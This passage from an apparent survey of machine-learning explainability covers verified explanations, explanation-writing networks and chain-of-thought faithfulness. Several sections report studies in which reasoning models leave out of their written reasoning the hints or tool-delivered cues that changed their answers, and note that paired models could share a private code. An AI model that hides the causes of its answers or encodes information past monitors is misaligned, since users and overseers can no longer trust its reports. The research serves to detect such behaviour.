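They conclude that the difference lies in what the numbers mean. A loan application has named inputs such as income, while a photograph has only pixels. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a distance formula alone cannot separate an explanation from an attack. The generator needs to search at a semantic level, such as the higher-level model of the birds with its five named variables. The smallest change there might be from a hooked beak to a straight one, which the generator can put into words.

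The semantic level has to be connected to the network. A second program could redraw the photograph with a straighter beak, so that the generator can check whether the label changes. Another option is to search among the network's neurons. Browne and Swift imagine explaining that an image would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a neuron for hubcaps had had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. They considered neurons with clear meanings the exception, but more recent work on naming neurons makes the idea more realistic. Someone would still have to check that a photograph with more hubcaps produces the higher activation, because otherwise the counterfactual might describe a state that no ordinary picture can cause.

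### Predictive features that people cannot see

An experiment by Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), suggests that adversarial noise is often meaningful and that the network's response to it is often not a malfunction.

They began with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and ships. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and made a tiny adversarial change that led a trained network to output that class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

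The new network got about 63 per cent right, compared with about 95 per cent for a network trained in the usual way. If the changes had been meaningless, it would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10 per cent. In a stricter version, every class received the label of the next class on the list, so all the visible evidence pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got about 44 per cent right.

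The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Training a network only for accuracy does not prevent it from using these patterns, even though people cannot see them. The experiment does not show that every adversarial change contains such a pattern, or how much a network's decisions about ordinary photographs depend on them.

For Browne and Swift's argument, this means that a feature can affect the network's output even if people have no word for it. The bird classifier may rely partly on a fine texture that is more common in photographs of albatrosses than of grebes. An explanation in terms of beaks and necks would then be easy to understand but would leave out part of the reason for the label. A generator could report that some of the evidence had no name, and estimate how much by removing the patterns that people cannot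 see and measuring how far the score falls.

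## The computing cost of an explanation with a guarantee

A heat map that highlights an albatross's beak does not guarantee that the label would stay the same if the rest of the photograph changed. Some researchers therefore compute explanations that come with a mathematical proof that the label would not change. The proof makes the explanation faithful in this sense, but it can take a great deal of computing time.

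### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the decision, whatever the values of the other features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this term. Other researchers speak of abductive explanations, usually when no feature in the set is redundant. In symbols, a set S is a sufficient reason for the decision of a model f on an input x if

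f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on all features in S

A small example is a model that computes the majority of three bits. It outputs 1 if at least two of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1,1,0), it outputs 1.

| Bits held fixed | Inputs still possible | Outputs | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 110, 111 | 1, 1 | yes |
| First and third | 100, 110 | 0, 1 | no |
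| Second and third | 010, 110 | 0, 1 | no |
| First only | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | no |

The first two bits are therefore a sufficient reason. All three bits are too, but the complete input to any model is a sufficient reason and explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A small set would also show the doctor which facts were enough to settle MYCIN's diagnosis.

### The deletion algorithm

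*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) describes the standard way to find a set of features that guarantees the network's decision. The program starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. It checks each removal with a verifier, a second program that either proves that the decision cannot change or finds an input for which it does.

```
S = all features
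for each feature i:
    free i, along with every feature already removed from S
    if the verifier proves that the decision cannot change,
        remove i from S
return S
```

For the majority model, the algorithm starts by freeing the first bit. The input could then be (0,1,0), which gives 0, so the first bit stays in the set. The second bit stays for the same reason. Freeing the third bit cannot change the output, so the algorithm removes it and returns the first two bits.

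One pass over the features is enough, because if freeing a feature could change the decision early in the run, it could still do so later, when more features are free.

The algorithm can't save time by checking each feature separately and then removing all the harmless ones together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that two features may be irrelevant individually but critical jointly. In the majority model with input (1,1,1), changing any one bit doesn't affect the output, but changing two turns it to 0.

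The number of verifier calls equals the number of features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 calls if each pixel counts as one feature, or 150,528 if each colour value does. The 50,176 calls would take almost 14 hours at one second each, or about five weeks at one minute each.

Some programs test whole batches of pixels and split a batch in half when the proof fails. This helps when large parts of the picture are irrelevant. But De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, found that batch testing was usually slower on larger networks than testing pixels one by one, because most batches failed and splitting them added proof attempts.

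### Why one verifier call is hard

A network is easy to check when each ReLU is fixed to either pass its input on or output zero, because the network then reduces to a weighted sum. But when pixels can vary, many ReLUs could do either. Twenty such ReLUs allow up to 1,048,576 combinations, and each additional one doubles that maximum.

Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is 0.5 plus the first neuron minus the second. The decision changes if the output falls below 0. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so a simple bound puts the output between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't rule out a change. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases: if x is negative, both neurons output 0, and otherwise both output x and cancel out. The output is 0.5 in both cases, so the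 decision cannot change.

In a large network, each half may need splitting again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Programs therefore set a time limit, and the verifier stops without an answer if it reaches that limit.

Even a cleverer verifier may be slow in general, because ReLU networks can encode any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues show that, for inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A verifier that could quickly decide whether some input makes a network built from these parts output 1 could also quickly decide whether some assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. Computer scientists have looked for a fast general method for that problem for decades without finding one.

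### Sets that cannot shrink and the smallest set

The deletion algorithm returns a minimal set, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. This set can be larger than a minimum set, which has the fewest features of any sufficient reason.

Suppose a model labels a bird an albatross if it has a hooked beak, or if it has both a white neck and a black back. A particular bird has all three features. If the algorithm tries to remove the beak from the explanation first, it can, because the neck and back still guarantee the label. It must then keep both of those, which gives a minimal set of two features. If it starts with the neck and back instead, it removes both and returns the beak alone.

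In practice, the order can greatly affect the size of the explanation. De Palma and colleagues tested several orders on a small network for traffic signs. One left an average of 737 pixels in the explanation and another left 352. Boumazouza and colleagues note that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

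### How hard the questions are for different models

Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output:

- A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.
- A decision diagram tests one feature at a time, like a decision tree, but its branches can merge again. The diagrams in the comparison never test a feature twice on the same path.
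- A multilayer network has layers of ReLUs.

For each type, they worked out how the difficulty of a question grows with the size of the model. The easiest questions can be answered in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A question is in NP if a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence is slow. It is in coNP if the same is true for a "no". The hardest questions in these two classes are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

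| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

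Checking whether a set of features is sufficient to guarantee a network's output is coNP-complete. A single counterexample shows that the set is not sufficient, but a proof that it is sufficient has to cover every combination of values the other features can take.

Finding a small set is harder still, because the program has to search through the possible sets and check each one against every value of the features outside it. This puts the question in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if a program could get instant answers to NP questions. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many inputs make a formula true, and computer scientists generally believe that these are harder than anything else in the table.

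For a linear model, a program can find the smallest sufficient set quickly. It ranks the features by how strongly each supports the decision, takes the top k, and checks whether they guarantee the decision in the worst case for the rest. Majority is a linear model with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. For the input (1,1,0), the first two bits support the decision and the third counts against it. The first two reach the threshold on their own, so they are sufficient.

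Decision diagrams have no such shortcut, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. A person can follow a tree's path to its answer, and the features on that path are always a sufficient reason, but they may not be the smallest one. A tree for the albatross rule might test the neck and then the back, and reach the label without testing the beak, so the path gives two features even though the beak alone would be enough.

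Simple models therefore keep only part of their advantage. Checking a set is fast for a tree, so the deletion algorithm quickly returns a minimal set, but this may not be the smallest one, and finding the smallest can take much longer in the worst case. Counting is harder for linear models than for decision diagrams. A generator would have to count to report how often birds with a hooked beak get the label "albatross" when all combinations of the other features are equally likely.

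### What the worst case leaves open

These results concern the hardest models of each type. The proofs for neural networks use networks built to encode difficult formulas, and a network trained on bird photographs may be very different from these. A verifier might answer most questions about it with simple bounds. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to explain in practice. They also do not claim that computing time measures how well people understand a model.

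Depth may be one such property. They proved that the question about changing at most k features is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a standard type of assumption in complexity theory and with a limit on the precision of the weights. This is still a worst-case result, so only measurements can show how long it takes to explain a trained network.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

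Most recent work on networks weakens the guarantee to make the proofs feasible. It lets each free pixel change by a limited amount rather than take any value. For colour photographs, De Palma and colleagues used limits of up to 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof covers images in which the water behind the albatross is slightly lighter or darker, but not images in which a lawn replaces the sea.

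The table shows their results for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| ReLUs in the network | Largest change allowed | Average time per image | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 255 |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the allowed change differs, and the last row is an average over only three images. But the explanation for the largest network contains 58 per cent of the picture, which is too much to be useful to a reader.

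The largest explanations also contain pixels that may not matter. If the verifier runs out of time while checking a pixel, the algorithm has to keep that pixel to preserve the guarantee. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard method took just over seven hours per image on small colour photographs and kept 731 of 1,024 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample for any of the 731, so the algorithm kept them all because of timeouts.

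An alternative from De Palma and colleagues puts unresolved pixels in a separate group and lets them vary during later checks, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the label. On the same photographs, it took 109 minutes and kept 733 pixels. It found counterexamples for 467 of those pixels, so a reader can at least concentrate on them.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs ranges wide enough to include the original network's outputs, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time for small colour photographs from 31 to 20 minutes, and for traffic signs from 6.5 to 2.8 hours.

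They also tested Anchors, a much faster method that looks for sufficient sets by sampling, without proving them sufficient. It took about a second per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits and 3 per cent of the colour photographs, even though the allowed changes were small.

Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels with one calculation. Suppose the albatross score leads the grebe score by 2 points when every pixel is fixed, and that freeing three pixels could reduce the lead by at most 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 points. The method can free any two of them together, but not all three, because the total of 2.2 exceeds the lead. They used it to produce what they describe as the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet on small colour photographs. The bounds may overestimate how much the lead would shrink, so a set that the method cannot reduce further may still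 contain unnecessary pixels.

All these networks are small by current standards, and the one with 230,000 ReLUs was easier to verify than most because its designers had trained it to be. Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network has about 13.6 million ReLUs, nearly 60 times as many, and its input images have 49 times as many pixels as the small colour photographs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), still describes verification as an open problem. The competition allows at most six hours for all the calls in a benchmark, less than half the time the albatross photograph would need at one second per call.

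### Explaining the symbolic decision first

A program can avoid much of this work if the network only supplies inputs to explicit rules. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a small network labels each part of an input and a symbolic program makes the final decision from the labels. The method first finds a minimal set of labels that is enough to determine the decision. It then runs the deletion algorithm only on the parts of the input that produced those labels.

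In one example, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and concludes that the first is not greater. The leading digits, 0 and 1, are enough to show this, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 011 (three) and one starting with 1 is at least 100 (four). The program therefore has to explain only why the network read these two images as 0 and 1, and can ignore the other four images.

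In a larger test, the system had to find the shortest path through a grid of 25 cells that avoided a ghost. On average, the length of the path depended on 18 per cent of the cells, or between four and five. The complete explanation took about eight minutes to compute and contained 16 per cent of the pixels. Its guarantee held for all values of the other pixels, not just for small changes. A single large network trained on the whole task was too big for the verifier to explain in a reasonable time.

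The savings depend on how many labels the decision uses. If the system had to explain why 101 equals 101, all six digits would matter and it would have to explain every image. The method also benefits from small networks. The network for the grid needs only a single hidden layer of 128 neurons because it processes one cell at a time.

Paul and colleagues also require the network to process each part independently. They show that, under this requirement, the combined set of pixels is minimal if the symbolic explanation and each pixel explanation are minimal. A bird classifier that predicted beak shape, beak colour and neck colour from the same photograph would not meet the independence requirement. Its combined set of pixels would still guarantee the label, but might include unnecessary pixels.

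### Proven pixels without names

Suppose a verifier with unlimited time returned a minimal set of pixels for the albatross photograph. The birdwatcher would know that the label could not change as long as those pixels stayed the same. But, as with a heat map, she would not know which property of the beak the network had used, because fixing the beak's pixels fixes both its shape and its colour.

Even the position of the pixels can be misleading. Paul and colleagues observed that if the deletion algorithm starts at the top left of an image, most of the remaining pixels are near the bottom. They therefore removed dark pixels and pixels near the edges first, which made the explanations look better. This order is reasonable for bright digits in the middle of a picture, but it means an explanation's appearance partly reflects its designers' expectations about where the evidence should be.

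Part of the hierarchical explanation of the binary numbers can be put into words: the first number starts with 0 and the second with 1. Those words come from the labels the designers gave the network's outputs. Below that level, the explanation of why the network read an image as 0 is again a set of unnamed pixels.

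## Explanations written as sentences

Researchers can also train a neural network to write its explanation in English, which can name things instead of pointing to unnamed pixels. But even a fluent explanation is faithful only if the causes of the decision also shaped the words.

### A second network that writes the reasons

The system that Hendricks and colleagues built in 2016 used two networks to produce the albatross sentence. The first, a convolutional classifier with 84 per cent accuracy, passed the predicted species and 8,192 numbers from its second-to-last layer to the second network. The second network completed the sentence "This is a Laysan albatross because…" one word at a time, using the species, those numbers and the words so far.

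The second network learned to write from human descriptions, five for each photograph. Nobody had asked the people who wrote them to explain a label, only to describe the bird. Training increased the value of

log p(human sentence | photograph, species) + λR

The first term rewards the network for imitating the human descriptions. R is a reward for sentences that are specific to the species, and λ sets its weight. To calculate R, the network generates a sentence, and a third network predicts the species from that sentence alone. R is the probability that the third network assigns to the correct species. If R is 0.05 for "a bird with a white neck" and 0.6 for "a bird with a hooked yellow beak and a black back", training reinforces the second sentence 12 times as strongly.

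Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four simpler versions. The similarity score in the table counts phrases that a generated sentence shares with human descriptions of the same photograph and gives rare phrases more weight. For the last column, two experienced birdwatchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank.

| What the writing network received | Reward for specific sentences | Similarity to human descriptions | Average rank |
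|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | no | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Species | no | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph and species | no | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph | yes | 51.9 | 3.22 |
| Photograph and species | yes | 56.7 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on both measures. The version in the second row never received the photograph, so it wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. It still matched the human descriptions slightly better than the version that received only the photograph, and the birdwatchers ranked it second. Evidently, a sentence can seem like a good explanation even if it lists only the usual traits of the species.

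The reward encourages such sentences. The third network doesn't receive the photograph, so "red eye" gets the same reward for a grebe whether or not its eye is visible. Only the first term of the formula discourages mentioning traits the photograph doesn't show.

Hendricks and colleagues also gave the writing network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the wrong label, "painted bunting". The network wrote about "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", colours the swallow does not have. The label therefore partly caused the sentence, but an explanation is faithful only if whatever caused the label also determines the reasons in the sentence.

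The 8,192 numbers could provide that connection, because they come from the classifier. If the classifier relied on the open sea, they probably contain some trace of it. But the writer was trained to use the numbers to imitate human descriptions, not to show how much each one contributed to the label. People describing a bird mostly mention its beak and feathers, so the writer's sentences probably would too.

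### Tying phrases to parts of the photograph

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues later addressed the false details in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018). They sampled 100 sentences per photograph from the earlier system and split them into phrases such as "red beak". A separate model searched the photograph for the region that best fitted each phrase. A "phrase critic" then scored every sentence by how well its phrases matched their regions, and the program chose the best of the fluent ones. The researchers trained the critic to score correct sentences higher than altered versions, in which, for example, "yellow belly" became "yellow beak".

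Human annotators looked at 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was accurate in 62 per cent of the critic's sentences, compared with 52 per cent for the 2016 system (60 and 51 per cent in the paper's main text). This is an improvement, but more than a third of the critic's sentences still contained an error. In one case, the program described a bird's black beak as red when the bird was holding a red fruit.

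The critic makes the sentence match the photograph more closely by checking details such as whether the beak is red. It does not check whether the classifier used the beak to reach its decision, which the researchers acknowledge by calling the sentences "rationalizations".

The same is true of the program's answers about a foil. When asked why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, it looks for a typical cormorant trait that fits the photograph badly, and answers that the bird does not have a long flat bill. The answer is correct, but the program never tests whether a long flat bill would have changed the classifier's label.

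### Hints that change the answer

A language model can explain its own answers. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can directly affect the answer, because the model generates each word from all the text before it. But that text also includes the prompt, and something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

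Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out causes of its answer. Suppose a model answers "grebe" to a multiple-choice question, but switches to "gull" when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "gull". The hint presumably caused the switch, so if the reasoning discusses only the bird's plumage, it has left out a cause of the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such cues influenced answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length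 is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

Young tested 12 models with public weights on the same kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

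These percentages also depend on who or what judges the texts. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The content of the hint affects the rates too. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

### Cues from emails and other tools

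In practice, a cue may reach a model through a tool, such as a program that searches the user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. One scenario is a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model receives evidence of the user's political views, either as a summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which it must infer them. This evidence appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

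The researchers counted how often the answer took the user's side, and in how many of those cases the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Merely mentioning the user's views did not count. Unstated adoption is then

share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those with a stated decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60 per cent of those include a stated decision to follow it, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no such statement.

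In all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the user's views. The difference between user and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information reduced the gap in unstated adoption for seven models but widened it for four.

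Some of this agreement with the user may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers then followed the cue, but a model that picked sides at random might also agree with the user fairly often. If the cue did not influence an answer, the reasoning could hardly report that it did. Coincidence is less likely to explain the difference between cues in the user's message and cues in the tool, because the text of the cue was identical in both.

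They also measured how much the reasoning helps someone looking for hidden influence. A second language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and rated how far each answer was tailored to the user. With the reasoning, it would rate a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The reasoning added only 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

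### What an omitted hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since every explanation is selective. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classified at least 80 per cent of cases as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

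They also found that some of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write about grey wings, and the grey wings might then lead it to answer "gull". The stated reason would be a real cause of the answer, but it wouldn't explain that the model considered the wings instead of the red eye because of the professor's opinion.

Their other argument is weaker. They generated many reasoning texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 texts. But the chance rises with the number of texts even if mentions are rare. If 5 per cent of texts mention the hint, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one of 16 texts will mention it (1 − 0.95¹⁶), but a user who receives a single explanation has only a 5 per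 cent chance of seeing the hint. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra texts made little difference.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) studied the link between reasoning and answers by comparing the reasoning texts from cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The texts in these pairs were 96 per cent as similar as those in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. If nearly the same text can precede either answer, something else probably decided between them. However, the similarity measure is crude, because adding "not" can reverse an argument while barely changing the text.

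### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Hint tests look for failures, but an explanation can omit a cause and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much the explanations of 18 models helped other models predict their behaviour. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. A predictor then guesses the model's answer for a similar patient who differs in up to two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

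gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 per cent. The 18 models achieved gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

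However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This is the best evidence here that self-explanations carry information about decisions, but the inputs were already named features, such as a patient's age. The test also doesn't show where the useful information comes from. A model could predict its own behaviour from general knowledge of its tendencies, without access to what happened during the decision.

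Developers do not test written reasoning uniformly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

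A researcher can test whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the statements change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

For a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. While the model answered, he added the numbers for "dust" to its activations in one layer.

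A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The last condition matters because a model that had already written about dust could infer the injection by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one, so their false alarm rate is probably below about 3 per cent.

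To test whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. The number of yes answers did not increase.

These results establish a causal link between an internal state and a sentence about it, which the bird explanations lacked. But the model fails to report the injected concept in about four out of five trials. In one failed trial with "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting any injected thought but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected the sentence without being reported. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent further details, such as a claim that a thought felt intense.

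A second experiment is closer to explaining a decision. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, the model often accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it. The model's explanation therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as a faithful explanation should. It was still wrong about the cause, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

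### Replications and objections

Other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected concepts in models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists several of these studies. In one, a little extra training raised detection to up to 95.5 per cent, and the model named 71.2 per cent of concepts that had not appeared in its training, with no false alarms. A model can evidently learn to report far more than it does by default. But the training concerned only artificial injections, so the model's explanations of ordinary decisions might not improve.

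The main objection is that the models may detect only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites experiments in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a comparable change to their input text. Detecting that something is unusual would explain how a model can report an injection, but not how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, which matters more for explanation.

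*Latent Introspection* also found a gap between what a model computes and what it writes. The models it tested usually denied that an injection had taken place, but the probabilities they assigned to possible next words differed depending on whether there had been one. Information about the internal state had reached the output layer and was lost when the model chose its words. A model's answer about its reasons can therefore leave out information that its probabilities contain.

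### Training a model to read activations

Researchers can train a second language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about a model's activations, rather than rely on that model to describe itself. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains a question in English and several placeholder words. As the oracle processes each placeholder, the program adds one of the other model's activations to the oracle's own, so the oracle receives the activations much as it receives words. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they know, such as which words came before or after the recorded activation.

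The oracle is often a copy of the model it reads, with some additional training. This presumably helps, because both start out with the same internal representations. But an oracle can fail to put into words information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that further training has left with blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may be absent from the activations, or the oracle may not have learned to report it.

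A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English text. A second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the original activation:

```
activation  →  verbalizer  →  English text  →  reconstructor  →  estimated activation
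```

After an initial round of supervised training, the two models train together. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate is to the original activation. The reconstructor's only information about the activation comes from the text, so omitting important information lowers the verbalizer's reward.

### Checking a translation without a reference text

One can compare a translation from French with the work of another translator, but nobody has the correct English text for an activation. The most direct substitute is to measure how well the reconstructor did:

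variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstructions / error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the score is 0.7. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The paper objects that the score compares activations and does not check the statements in the text. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle share a private code in which "teapot" stands for a seabird, so that false text would produce an excellent reconstruction. More realistically, the verbalizer could be rewarded for a plausible but wrong detail. For example, "a pelican over the sea" might help to reconstruct an activation produced by a passage about an albatross.

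Researchers can detect some of these errors because they know which passage the model was given. If the translation mentions a pelican and the passage does not, the translation is wrong about the passage. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the texts contained false claims of this type, and that their rate did not fall with further training, even though reconstruction improved.

Another test uses facts that researchers know but the passage does not state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes activations from a model reading blog posts, extracts from books and English essays, and checks whether the translations reveal the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time for the three age groups and a ninth of the time for the nine languages, if all were equally common.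 The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could still produce a correct answer by itself, for example by guessing a blogger's age from the topic of the post.

Many statements are too vague to be right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a method that samples several answers and keeps only those that agree. This removes random errors, but not a mistake that an oracle makes every time.

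None of these tests shows that the model used the information to make its decision. To show that, someone has to change the information and run the model again, as with a named neuron.

The reconstructor makes such an experiment possible. Suppose an autoencoder for the bird classifier translated an activation as "a seabird with a hooked beak, above open water". A researcher could change "hooked" to "straight", reconstruct the activation from the new text, put it back into the classifier and see whether the albatross score falls. She should compare the new score with the score from a reconstruction of the unedited text, not from the original activation, because a reconstruction that loses 20 to 40 per cent of the variance might change the label even without the edit.

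## Extracting a higher-level model from a trained network

Researchers can search a trained network for the variables of a higher-level model instead of translating its activations into sentences. They can look for a concept chosen in advance, use a program to list whatever features it finds, or propose a complete higher-level model and test whether the network behaves like it.

### From example photographs to a direction

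Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures whether a chosen concept pushes the network towards a class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines the concept with examples instead of a formula. To test "hooked beak", a researcher collects photographs of hooked beaks and random photographs. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

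She runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the hooked-beak side.

The next step measures how the albatross score changes when the activations move a little in that direction. If f(x) stands for the layer's activations for a photograph x, and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the albatross score, the sensitivity is

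S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of albatross photographs for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always pushes towards "albatross", and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. Their average activations are 4 and 5 for the hooked beaks, and both 1 for the random photographs. A simple alternative to training a classifier is to take the difference between the averages, (3, 4), and scale it to length 1, which gives v = (0.6, 0.8). For one albatross photograph, the gradient is (2, −0.5), so S = 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. For another, it is (0.5, −1), so S = −0.5. If S is positive for 80 of 100 albatross photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

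The score counts only signs, so a concept that barely affects the network's output for each photograph gets a 1, the same as a concept that determines every label. Like the gradient, the score can also miss a cause whose effect has reached its limit.

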